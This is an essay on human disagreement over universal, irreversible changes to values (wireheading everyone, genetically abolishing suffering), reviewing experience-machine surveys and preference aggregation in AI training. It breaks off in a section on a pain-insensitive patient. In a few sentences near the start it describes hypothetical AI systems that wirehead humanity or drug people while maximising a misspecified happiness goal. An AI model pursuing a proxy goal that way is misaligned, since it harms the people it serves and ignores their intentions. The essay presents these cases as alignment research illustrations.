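# Human disagreement over irreversible changes to everyone's values, and what it means for aligning AI

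## What makes this kind of choice different

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, with an electrode, a drug or some future technique, instead of through the events and activities that usually cause it. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and found that the animals would press a lever repeatedly to receive the current. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss a much larger version, in which every living person would be given permanent, intense pleasure. Some think this would be the best thing that could happen to humanity, while others think it would be a catastrophe, not much better than extinction.

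The question now arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions, preferences and values. A very capable AI might be able to wirehead everyone, and might do so even if nobody intended it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) pointed out that a powerful machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure could use drugs, neurosurgery or nanotechnology to attach maximum pleasure to one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. Even an AI that works as intended and does what humans want needs some way to proceed when humans want opposite things.

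The choice of whether to wirehead everyone has four features. It is universal, applying even to the people who opposed it. It is irreversible. It changes people's values, so that they want different things afterwards. And people disagree about it. Proposals to redesign humans so that no one suffers, or to make everyone more moral by medical means, can share all four features.

Many ordinary decisions have two or three of these features but are easier to handle because they lack the rest. A new income tax is contested and binds its opponents, but a later parliament can repeal it, and those opponents will still be there to vote for the repeal, with their opinions unchanged. A tattoo is close to permanent, and it may even slightly change what its owner wants, since some people grow fond of theirs only after getting it. But it affects only one person. Everyone else can look at the result and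 decide against getting one, and a friend without a tattoo can still tell the owner that it was a mistake. A universal option leaves nobody outside it who could make that judgment.

Extinction is universal and irreversible, but it leaves no one with new values who could be glad it happened. Wireheading would leave billions of people who were glad. One of the main disputes is whether this later approval (endorsement of a change by people whose values it altered) counts for anything. Finally, if every person alive asked for wireheading, one could still doubt their wisdom or worry about their descendants, but the decision would not override anyone's wishes.

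### Two kinds of irreversibility

Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" in writing on sustainable development and the precautionary principle. Changes to human values require a further distinction, based on what prevents people from going back.

A change is physically irreversible when no available means would restore the earlier state. For example, brain tissue destroyed by surgery does not grow back. In Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment, an all-powerful genie receives one moral code and enforces it until the end of time. This would also be physically irreversible, because people would have no way to change the code even if they detested it.

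With the other kind, the means of return exist, but nobody left wants to use them. Suppose a wireheading implant has an off switch within everyone's reach. If the implant also removes every wish for anything except the pleasure, no one will ever touch the switch. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, describes milder cases of this. People will probably become able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and some could use that ability to make them permanent. The essay's examples are a religious zealot who chooses unshakeable certainty and an ideologue who chooses an irrevocable preference for one political party.

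When the values that determine the long-term future of life originating on Earth become fixed in some such way, so that nothing can change them any longer, the result is value lock-in (EA Forum, *Value lock-in*). Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) sets out a common objection to worrying about such outcomes, which is that the effects of any action "wash out" over a long enough period, except in the case of extinction. A change that nobody wants to undo would be another exception. The effects of old decisions fade partly because later people want something else and act accordingly, which would not happen here.

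When a physical obstacle prevents people from undoing a change they dislike, they can look for a remedy, and technical progress may supply one. But nobody will look for a remedy if nobody wants to go back, and the absence of complaints is then no evidence that the change was good. An engineer who checked only whether the implant could be turned off would certify it as reversible, even if nobody who had it would want to turn it off.

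### What people disagree about

Two people who both reject universal wireheading may agree on little else. Part of their disagreement is factual, since they may differ over whether the pleasure would last, or whether wireheaded people would still talk to each other, raise children and keep the electricity running. Muehlhauser and Helm cite what two neuroscientists called an emerging consensus that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, not a sensation itself. If this is right, it may be possible to attach the gloss to an active life as well as a passive one, and someone who objected only to the passivity might drop the objection.

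Other people could accept all the same predictions and still disagree because they value different things. Hedonists about well-being think that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it, so they would consider a life of endless pleasure close to ideal. Someone who also cares about knowledge, friendship or achievement might see it as an enormous loss. The best-known argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user likes.

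The choice also raises the question of who may decide for others. A convinced hedonist can hold that nobody has the right to wirehead an unwilling neighbour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that a large total benefit to other people does not cancel. He also treats the authority to choose an AI's principles as a separate problem. He argues that the central task is to find a fair way to select principles for people who hold different reasonable beliefs about value, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines.

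More research could narrow the factual disagreement but could not settle the rest by itself. Gabriel relies on the philosophical distinction between facts and values: no amount of data about what people do or believe establishes what they ought to do, since people can be mistaken. In practice, the sources of disagreement mix. If someone says only "no" to wireheading, we can't tell whether they fear side effects, think pleasure is not enough, or deny that anyone may impose it. This is a problem for a machine that has to learn from such answers.

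### Value learning and a divided population

Value learning means building an AI that infers what humans want from evidence and acts on the inference, instead of following a fixed list of goals. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, illustrates the trouble with fixed goals using a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise positive emotions in faces, voices and body language, then having a more intelligent system produce as many of them as possible. Soares objects that the most efficient method would be to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system could drug those humans. If the programmers forbid drugs, the system moves to the nearest method still available, such as manipulating the brain's pleasure centres, and so accidentally wireheads everyone. Soares compares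 value learning to recognising cats in video. Writing a formal rule by hand for what a cat looks like is hopeless, or nearly so, but a program can learn to do it from labelled examples. A value learner would take in human choices, statements and ratings, form a model of what people want, and select the action that the model scores highest.

People's behaviour provides little evidence about what they would want in a choice like wireheading everyone. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a "value generalization problem", in which humans care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. Nobody has yet had to choose for the whole species, and Gabriel argues that preferences inferred from behaviour are reliable only for choices that people encounter in real life.

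Even if the AI correctly inferred exactly what each person wants, a divided population would give it no single target. If some people want a change, others want to prevent it, and the change must apply to everyone or no one, then there is no further fact about "what humans want" for the AI to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that in formal models with many stakeholders, no single objective satisfies everyone at once, even when their preferences stay fixed. Soares left open how to resolve conflicting preferences and whether children, animals and future people count. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) observes that discussions of how an AI should respond when humans want to modify it or shut it down assume some mechanism for resolving disagreements about values, and offer limited guidance where human experts remain divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent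 extrapolated volition, is based on what people would want if they knew more and had thought more, but they might still disagree then.

### A numerical example

Take a population of 100 people and one proposed change that would apply to all of them. Each person rates the change on a scale where life as it is now scores 0. Beforehand, 55 people rate the change at +20 and 45 people rate it at −60, so a small majority is mildly in favour and a large minority is strongly against. The change then alters what everyone wants. Afterwards all 100 people rate it at +100, against 0 for their old life. Four simple decision rules give these results:

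| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote before the change | 55 for, 45 against | Accept |
| Sum of earlier ratings | (55 × 20) − (45 × 60) = 1,100 − 2,700 = −1,600 | Reject |
| Sum of later ratings | 100 × 100 = +10,000 | Accept |
| Unanimity before the change | 45 people object | Reject |

The vote and the sum of earlier ratings use the same people at the same moment but still conflict, because the vote counts only how many people are on each side, while the sum also counts how strongly each person feels. The sum of later ratings gives the most lopsided answer, but people give those ratings using the values that the change gave them. Requiring unanimity would protect each of the 45 opponents, but it would also let one person block something that the other 99 want.

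After the change, the rules no longer conflict. Even if going back were physically easy, a proposal to do so would lose a vote by 100 to 0, people's new ratings of it would total −10,000, and no one would consent to it.

The figures are imaginary. Both sums also assume that ratings from different people can be meaningfully added, which philosophers and economists dispute. Muehlhauser and Helm list comparing different people's utility (roughly, how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences) among the difficulties facing machines that maximise a total. One person's −60 and another's +20 belong in the same sum only if both people use the same unit, and it is unclear how anyone would check. If the opponents express themselves more forcefully, so that each of their points is worth 0.4 of a supporter's point, their 2,700 shrinks to 1,080, the sum of earlier ratings becomes +20, and the verdict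 changes to acceptance. It is also unclear whether a −60 by someone's earlier values and a +100 by the same person's later values lie on one scale. The vote and the unanimity rule avoid these problems by using only the direction of each preference, but they leave out how much anyone stands to lose.

AI developers already use a rule for combining conflicting judgments, often without describing it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping chatbots after their initial training, human annotators mark which of two responses they prefer. A statistical model converts these choices into a single score for each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The procedure has worked well on tasks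 where evaluators largely agree. Where they really disagree, fitting the score is a form of preference aggregation.

The usual formula sets the share of people who prefer one option to another equal to 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the options' scores. In the running example, the split of 55 to 45 gives d = ln(55/45), or about 0.20 in favour of the change. The strength of the opposition has no effect, because annotators report only which option they prefer. The 45 opponents could rate the change at −6,000 and d would still be 0.20. A further stage of training shifts the system towards higher-scoring options, and a parameter, β, controls how strongly. If the two options start out equally likely, β = 10 gives the change a probability of about 88 percent, and β = 50 gives it more than 99.9 percent. Halpern and colleagues warn of this magnification of small gaps. They add that when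 annotators disagree, many developers replace their answers with the majority's before fitting the scores. In this example, that would remove the 45 opponents' answers from the data.

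## Giving everyone a life of pure pleasure

Most research on attitudes to permanent pleasure starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about one person's choice. In the original version, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, users would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in, and expected most to refuse.

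Nozick designed the experience machine case to leave only one thing to decide. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the conditions. The machine works perfectly, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others. Readers should ignore the distress of making the decision and compare the machine with an ordinary life, not a life of torture. In the 1974 version, a stay in the machine lasts two years. In Nozick's 1989 version, it lasts for life, and the user forgets having entered.

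If hedonism about well-being were true, life in the machine would be better because it contains more pleasure. Yet most people prefer reality, and many philosophers concluded that contact with reality is good for people in itself. The preference doesn't strictly prove this, because the fact that people value something doesn't establish that it is good. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't is not making a mistake. Buscicchi finds the argument more convincing as an inference to the best explanation, in which so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is good for its own sake. This inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations, which most surveys since 2010 have tested.

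The experience machine also differs from wireheading. Its users get pleasure from simulated events, with other characters, difficulties and achievements, whereas a wireheaded person gets the pleasure directly. Someone could want the simulated events without wanting the pleasure alone.

### How many people would connect

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven tested a shorter version in 2018, and 71 percent were against connecting, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

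Professional philosophers refuse about as often. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked them, "Experience machine (would you enter?): yes or no?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77 percent of the 1,642 respondents accepted or leaned towards "no", 13 percent accepted or leaned towards "yes", and 10 percent gave some other answer. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the editors later wondered whether they should instead have asked what it would be rational to do. A philosopher might think it rational to enter and still admit to being too attached to family or too nervous to do it.

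A later survey found people much more willing to connect. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of workshop slides that were not peer reviewed, reports the answers of 140 Americans recruited online. They imagined being offered a permanent place in a machine they had already tried. Asked what would be best for them, 42 percent said they should accept. People who had felt depressed for more of the past week, or who were more interested in virtual reality, were less likely to say they should decline. Weijers called this part of the analysis "fishing" because he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. Still, it would make sense if people with less to lose were more willing to connect.

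People give mixed reasons for refusing. In the student survey, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Nine percent objected that coming out every two years would be depressing, which a hedonist could also object to because it means lost pleasure. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. Weijers attributed a further 10 percent to overactive imagination, including people who found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects that this count is unfair, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for staying out.

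Training in philosophy doesn't seem to remove these problems. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested the claim that experts are immune to them. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of laypeople either ignored a condition of the scenario or imagined something it did not contain; one philosopher, for example, answered that his girlfriend would be sad.

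### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two studies of it. In one, researchers gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, as a reward for filling in a questionnaire, then offered to swap it for the other item for free. Only about 10 percent accepted, although random allocation should have left roughly half with the item they liked less. In the other study, researchers asked two groups of electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had an expensive, reliable service and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 percent of each group chose the combination they already had, and only 6 percent chose the other group's.

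A person with a strong enough bias of this kind would refuse the experience machine even if they didn't care about reality at all. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this. The experimenter describes the option people rejected as their present state, then sees whether they still reject it. Adam Kolber had already suggested a reversed experience machine in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard tried several versions on undergraduates in a study published in 2010.

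In De Brigard's story, a stranger tells you that you have spent your whole life connected to a machine because of a mistake. You can remain connected, with your memory of the conversation erased, or "go back to your real life" (quoted in a 2022 blog post, *a response to experience machine*). The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent of students wanted to go back when the story gave no details about real life, and 13 percent did when real life meant a maximum security prison. They split evenly when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

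The prison result is the most striking of the three but is the weakest evidence of status quo bias, because a hedonist with no such bias would also stay out of prison. The Monaco result is harder to explain without that bias, since half the students turned down a real life that was probably more enjoyable than their own. But each version had only 24 respondents, so a result of 50 percent is compatible with anything from about 30 to 70 percent among students in general. De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's original scenario, so the size of the change can only be estimated by comparing them with other researchers' samples. In the version with no details about real life, 13 of the 24 chose to leave, even though any status quo bias would have favoured staying in the machine.

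Leaving the machine would also mean leaving everyone the participant has ever known. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and the workshop slides describe how Weijers tested it. Weijers told a second group of 101 people that all their family, friends and dependants had already moved into machines of their own, where nobody could contact them. The share who thought they should connect rose from 42 to 68 percent. So some of the apparent attachment to reality, or to the status quo, may be attachment to particular people. This matters for a universal option, because nobody would have family or friends outside to stay for.

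Weijers's student survey tried to remove the status quo altogether. Its main character, a stranger called Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and will forget having chosen. Asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5 percent of the students chose the machine. (Accounts of the sample differ. Rowland, whose reply comes next, gives 82 students, but a note in the original paper implies 77, and 42 out of 77 is exactly 54.5 percent.)

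Attachment to the status quo explains only part of the rise from 16 percent in Nozick's version. According to the slides, removing distractions from the story while still asking people about their own lives added about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead added another 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added 12 more. Only the last change directly targets the status quo, although people are presumably less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. Weijers concluded only that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

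### Rowland's defence of the argument against hedonism

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes some hedonists as going further and using these results to deny that any widespread anti-hedonist intuition exists. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that a person can choose the machine for Boris without being a hedonist, because they might think that reality is good for us but that pleasure matters more. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism.

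Let *p* be the value of the extra pleasure in the machine, *r* the value a person gives to contact with reality, and *s* the value they give to keeping the life they already have. In Nozick's scenario, a person connects only if *p* is greater than *r* + *s*. In De Brigard's reversal, if the machine life is more pleasant, they stay connected when *p* + *s* is greater than *r*. Weijers tried to make *s* zero, so that the choice depends on whether *p* is greater than *r*. Hedonism requires *r* to be zero, and none of these scenarios tests that directly.

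Rowland's own survey was designed to do so. It gave 81 people recruited online a version of the Boris story in which both lives would be equally happy and long. Boris has had half of his best experiences in each place, and he will die if he refuses to choose, so neither life is the default. In the notation above, *p* and *s* are now both zero, and anyone for whom *r* is above zero should choose reality. Seventy-three of the 81 did. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or still believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

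The surveys therefore need not conflict. Someone for whom *p* is 10, *r* is 6 and *s* is 5 would refuse Nozick's machine, because 10 is less than 11, but would stay in De Brigard's, because 15 is more than 6. They would choose the machine for Boris in Weijers's version and reality for him in Rowland's. These four answers look inconsistent, but they all follow from the same values.

One of Buscicchi's two objections to Rowland's study is that respondents had no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give. Rowland had anticipated this. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, but 90 percent chose reality, and only one of the 73 said in their written explanation that it made no difference. That is a reasonable answer, although people who had to pick an option may look for a reason to justify it afterward.

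The other objection is more damaging. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, a doctoral thesis that Weijers helped to supervise, calls it the Freebie Problem. Someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality if they lose no pleasure by doing so, in case they are wrong. We would therefore expect the 73 answers from people who value reality highly, but also from people who think there is a small chance that it matters slightly.

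Rowland's result still counts against the claim that the surveys reveal a population of hedonists. But it doesn't measure how large *r* is, and whether someone would accept wireheading depends on that size. A person could reject hedonism, give reality some weight, and still accept universal wireheading if the pleasure were intense enough. The survey also can't identify which hedonists think their view could justify imposing anything on other people.

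### Inglis's universal pleasure machine

All of these studies offered simulated lives. In *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, Inglis (2021) argues that this makes them poor tests of hedonism, whichever way people answer. An experience machine gives its users a rich life, possibly including the chance to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. In a talk on the paper at the University of Hong Kong, Inglis pointed out that someone who isn't a hedonist could choose such a machine. A mathematician could go on proving theorems inside one, and the proofs would be just as valid.

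In Inglis's alternative, every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. The survey question was, "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?" According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 5.3 percent said yes, and the study was the first of its kind at a Chinese university. Inglis concludes that Nozick was right to assume most people are not satisfied with hedonism, and that hedonism is a deficient theory of value.

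This survey comes closest to the choice of whether to wirehead everyone. Respondents considered a whole population given direct pleasure instead of a simulation, and judged whether that outcome was worth bringing about, not what someone would do with their own life. Support is far below the 42 percent who would enter an experience machine in Weijers's online survey, or the 54.5 percent who would choose one for Boris.

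Inglis removed the simulated events, extended the machine to everyone, changed the question and surveyed people in a different country, so it is hard to say which of these differences from the Boris study is responsible for the different result. A study that changed one of them at a time could show, for example, whether people object to a life of pure pleasure for anyone or only to giving it to everyone. The encyclopedia's summary also omits the sample size, which is needed to judge how precise the 5.3 percent figure is.

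People could answer "no" for several reasons. The question of whether this is "a good future that we should desire to achieve" combines a judgment of the outcome with a judgment about pursuing it. Someone who thought the future would be good, but that nobody may force it on others, would have no obvious way to answer. Even a hedonist about well-being could answer "no" if they believed that a good future also contains art, justice or a variety of species.

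Buscicchi suggests other distortions. Inglis made the machine universal partly to remove moral concerns, since nobody would be left outside to need help. But people tend to treat moral rules as applying to everyone and personal benefit as applying to individuals, so the word "everyone" might prompt them to think more about morality. Respondents may also have imagined the life as boring, which contradicts the scenario, or been disgusted by the comparison with heroin. More of them might have supported it if the same pleasure had been described in terms of a mother's joy or religious ecstasy.

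Status quo bias could also affect the answers, because the respondents all live in a world without the machine. A survey could reverse the question by describing a world in which every sentient being has always lived in constant pleasure, and asking whether someone should disconnect them all to give them lives like ours, with work, friendship, illness and grief. If most people said no to that too, attachment to the present state would explain at least part of Inglis's result. But they might also say no for a reason unrelated to bias, because disconnecting people would cause them pain, and most moral views treat causing pain as worse than failing to provide pleasure. If most said yes, the objection to universal pleasure would look much more robust.

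### The hedonist's case for connecting everyone

A hedonist can accept that universal wireheading is unpopular and still defend it, because the argument for it starts from what is good for one person and does not depend on popularity. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* bases hedonism on an "experience requirement", according to which something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* adds that, for a hedonist, pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. On this view, the source of the pleasure makes no difference in itself, so an hour of joy from an electrode is as good as an equally pleasant hour with a friend, and a lifetime of intense joy is better than any ordinary life.

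To justify a choice for everyone, hedonism needs a further premise, usually that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. The two premises together give hedonistic utilitarianism. A utilitarian has more reason to support connecting everyone than to connect alone. As the encyclopedia explains, a person who enters a machine by herself stops being useful to others. If she stays out and persuades two other people to connect, she produces two blissful lives instead of one. That reason for staying out disappears only when all other sentient beings are already inside and she has no obligations to future generations.

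If wireheaded people stopped having children, a utilitarian who counts possible future lives would have to subtract all the pleasure their descendants would have had. The plan would need a way to produce new people and keep the machines running, or the utilitarian would need a reason to leave those possible people out of the total.

The last step in the argument is to claim that the best outcome may be imposed on people who object. A hedonistic utilitarian gives an objection no weight of its own. In the running example, 45 of 100 people rate the change at −60, but a hedonist would leave those ratings out of the calculation. The hedonist would count any distress the opponents felt before the change and any pain during it, but afterward the opponents would be as happy as everyone else. The hedonist can also argue that their opposition is unreliable evidence against the change, because people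 resist unfamiliar changes even when those changes would be better for them.

Status quo bias supports this argument less than it may seem to. A preference that comes from a bias is poor evidence about what is valuable, but that does not make the opposite preference correct. The three steps described above suggest that the bias explains only some of the refusals. Showing that a preference is biased also doesn't settle whether anyone has the right to overrule it. Most people keep their current electricity tariff, but few would conclude that someone else should permanently choose a new one for them.

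### Reality, agency and pluralism

Nozick's objection that the experience machine would cut people off from reality needs some adjustment before it applies to wireheading. Users of the machine have false beliefs, for example that they have written a novel. Shelly Kagan made a similar point with a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them are deceiving him. A person in constant, contentless pleasure need not believe anything false, but they have no involvement with the world, including the people they used to love.

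How much the objection from reality counts probably depends on the form of wireheading. Hindriks and Douven also offered people an experience pill, which makes life feel much better but leaves their perception of the world unchanged. Support rose from 29 percent for the machine to 53 percent for the pill. This fits the view that many people mainly object to losing contact with the world. But pills are also more familiar than tanks and electrodes, and familiarity alone may explain some of the added support. Buscicchi regards the pill as a different thought experiment, since people must choose between pleasure and having feelings that suit their situation. For example, someone on the pill would presumably feel wonderful even at a funeral. The distinction matters here because wireheading might be compatible with an active life, and the strength of the objection would then depend on how much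 of that life remained.

People would also lose agency. They want to do things and make decisions, not only to feel as if they had. Users of the 1974 experience machine could choose their next experiences every two years, but in Inglis's version there is nothing left to choose. Hedonists answer that making decisions is valuable because of how it feels or what it leads to, and that no one in constant pleasure would miss it.

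In an earlier version of his published survey, Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In the published version, he said only that it felt as if they did. About 60 percent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris in the earlier version, against 54.5 percent in the published one. We would expect this difference if people care about agency, but with samples of this size it could easily be chance.

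*Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), a book by Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger about technologies that shape how people think and behave, argues that pluralism limits how humanity may be re-engineered. Pluralism here means accepting that people can reasonably hold different ideas of a good life. Universal wireheading would build one disputed idea of a good life into everyone, including people who had organised their lives around another. A monk, a surgeon and a parent of young children would all end up in the same condition. This objection would stand even if hedonism were true, because it concerns what people may do to others who reasonably disagree.

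The hedonist can reply that refusing to connect everyone also imposes something on people who disagree, because supporters of the change and everyone born later will suffer in ways it would have prevented. The hedonist can add that if variety in ways of life is valuable only because it makes people happier, it has no value once everyone is as happy as possible. A pluralist can answer that the two impositions are unequal, because supporters of wireheading who lose the argument can try again later, whereas opponents who lose will no longer want to object. Pluralism would also allow a compromise in which only the willing connect.

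On a rival theory of well-being, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. This theory usually counts against connecting to the experience machine, because most people want to live in contact with reality. But it implies that connecting would be good for the people who do want to connect. If wireheading removed every desire except the desire for pleasure, then by this theory everyone's new life would go very well, because of later approval that the change itself had produced.

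### What the surveys can show about disagreement

Almost all of the survey questions are about one person's life at a time. In the table below, "support" means the share of respondents who chose the machine, the pill or the pleasurable future.

| Survey | Whose life is at stake | Respondents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inglis, pure pleasure | Every sentient being's | At a Chinese university | 5.3% |
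| Rowland, equal pleasure | A stranger's | 81 recruited online | 10% |
| PhilPapers | One's own | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |
| Weijers, Nozick's scenario | One's own | 79 students | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | One's own | – | 29% |
| Weijers, slides | One's own | 140 Americans | 42% |
| De Brigard, no details of real life | One's own, already connected | 24 students | 46% |
| Hindriks and Douven, pill | One's own | – | 53% |
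| Weijers, Boris | A stranger's | 77 or 82 students | 54.5% |
| Weijers, family already connected | One's own | 101 Americans | 68% |

People's answers about one life do not show what they would choose for everyone. Someone who would happily enter the machine may think it monstrous to put others in it. Conversely, Löhr notes that some participants who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Apart from Inglis's study, the surveys therefore measure disagreement about the choice for everyone only indirectly, by showing how differently people weigh pleasure against other things.

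The samples are also a poor guide to humanity as a whole. Smith complained in 2011 that the early studies relied on students. Buscicchi replies that this complaint is misplaced because the researchers wanted to test whether philosophers' intuitions were reliable, not to find out what the whole world thinks. That is a fair defence of the studies for their original purpose, but not of using them to estimate how divided humanity is. Smith's own survey covered several groups in two countries, and 71 percent chose to stay in a machine they were already in. De Brigard had asked students a comparable question and found that 59 percent chose to stay, so students may not be very unusual, at least within the countries studied.

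Smith also objected that people filling in a questionnaire cannot put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the choice. Buscicchi thinks this detachment may improve their judgment about what is valuable. But a forecast of how people would react to an actual proposal to wirehead them would have to include their fear, anger and excitement, which these surveys do not measure.

The surveys also don't measure how strongly people feel. They could suggest how many of the 100 people in the running example would favour a change, but not whether the opponents' ratings should be −6 or −60. Even the number in favour depends on the question. The Boris survey would give almost exactly the example's 55 to 45 split, and the change would pass a majority vote. Inglis's question would give about 5 in favour and 95 against, and the change would fail. With the example's ratings of +20 and −60,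 the sum of earlier ratings would be −1,600 for the 55 to 45 split and −5,600 for the 5 to 95 split. The sum of later ratings would be the same for both, because it does not depend on what anyone wanted beforehand.

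## Redesigning humans so that no one suffers

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 that biotechnology should abolish suffering, first in humans and eventually in all animals that can feel. *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of a talk published on his website HedWeb, describes three ways to do this: electrodes in the brain, better drugs, and changes to human genes. He favours changing genes. He would also avoid giving everyone the same constant pleasure, which makes his proposal very different from universal wireheading.

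### Gradients of well-being

Pearce starts from the claim that better circumstances do not make people much happier for long. Twin studies suggest that everyone has a partly heritable level of happiness, or set point, around which their mood moves. He argues that wealth, political reform and even eternal youth would not change this level, so ending suffering requires changing the biology that determines it. *The hedonic treadmill and set point*, an essay on Pearce's work, objects that he treats two ideas as one. The hedonic treadmill is the process of getting used to good and bad events, while the set point is the level of happiness people return to. Slowing the treadmill might make the joy of a wedding last longer without making ordinary days any happier. Pearce's plan depends mainly on raising the set point.

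Pearce (2019) illustrates the redesign with rough numbers in *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*. If human feeling now ranges from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral, redesigned humans would live between +70 and +100. They would still feel better at some times than at others, and Pearce calls these differences gradients. Someone who touched a hot stove might drop from 95 to 72, notice that something was wrong, and pull their hand away. A wireheaded person would stay at 100 and leave their hand on the stove. Pearce therefore thinks that uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, at least unless machines take over every task that requires a response to danger. An entry on HedWeb (2026) still mentions that possibility as an option, though a more radical one than he is exploring.

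The plan depends on whether a fall from one pleasant state to a less pleasant one can protect people as pain does. Pearce cites people psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are always exceptionally cheerful but remain energetic and respond sensibly to events. A sceptic could answer that severe pain protects people because it is nearly impossible to ignore. If the less pleasant state were equally hard to ignore, people might want it to stop as desperately as we want pain to stop, and it would be unclear why we should call it pleasant. If it were easier to ignore, more people would be injured.

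### Why it divides people differently

Most objections to wireheading are about what people would lose, such as contact with reality, the ability to act, and other people. Pearce's redesigned humans could keep all of these. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still prefer Mozart, and a scientist could still care whether her theory was true. In the notation used for the experience machine, a person could give reality a very high value *r* and still accept the redesign, because they wouldn't lose contact with reality.

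In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce discusses why this future attracts some people while almost no one is drawn to "utilitronium", hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He suggests that one reason is that people do not expect to survive as themselves in undifferentiated bliss, whereas a higher set point seems to preserve their memories and most of their values. He leaves open whether they really would survive, and whether that matters morally.

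People who still object often think that some unpleasant feelings are the right ones to have. Imagine a mother at her child's funeral whose mood has fallen to +70, the lowest it can go. Pearce would say this dip can serve the function of grief by making her withdraw, remember and seek comfort. An opponent would reply that a woman who feels better than anyone alive today is not grieving, whatever she does. The two could agree about her behaviour and her brain and still disagree about whether anything was missing from her response.

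Pearce suspects that future generations will find such objections quaint. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares them to nineteenth-century resistance to painless childbirth. Charles Meigs, an American professor of obstetrics, called labour pains a "desirable, salutary and conservative manifestation of the life force". The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that familiar pain must serve a purpose. But redesigning humans differs from giving an anaesthetic, which wears off and which a woman can accept without deciding for anyone else.

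Some versions of the plan would also change people's present values more than others. Pearce says genetic engineers could preserve most existing preferences, but he would rather rewrite many of them, because evolution left humans with a taste for status and domination. A voter who supported the plan if it preserved most preferences might reject it if it rewrote many of them.

The redesign would probably happen gradually, as parents chose genes for their children, so there might never be a single vote on it. It could still become irreversible. Gene editing could in principle restore the old range of feeling, but Pearce finds it hard to imagine anyone at +70 wanting to explore the +60s, let alone anything below zero.

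### The FAAH-OUT case

Pearce's supporters often point to a Scottish woman who seems to live without much pain or anxiety. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that at 66 she took nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had suffered cuts, burns and a broken wrist without pain. She later got the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she had never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

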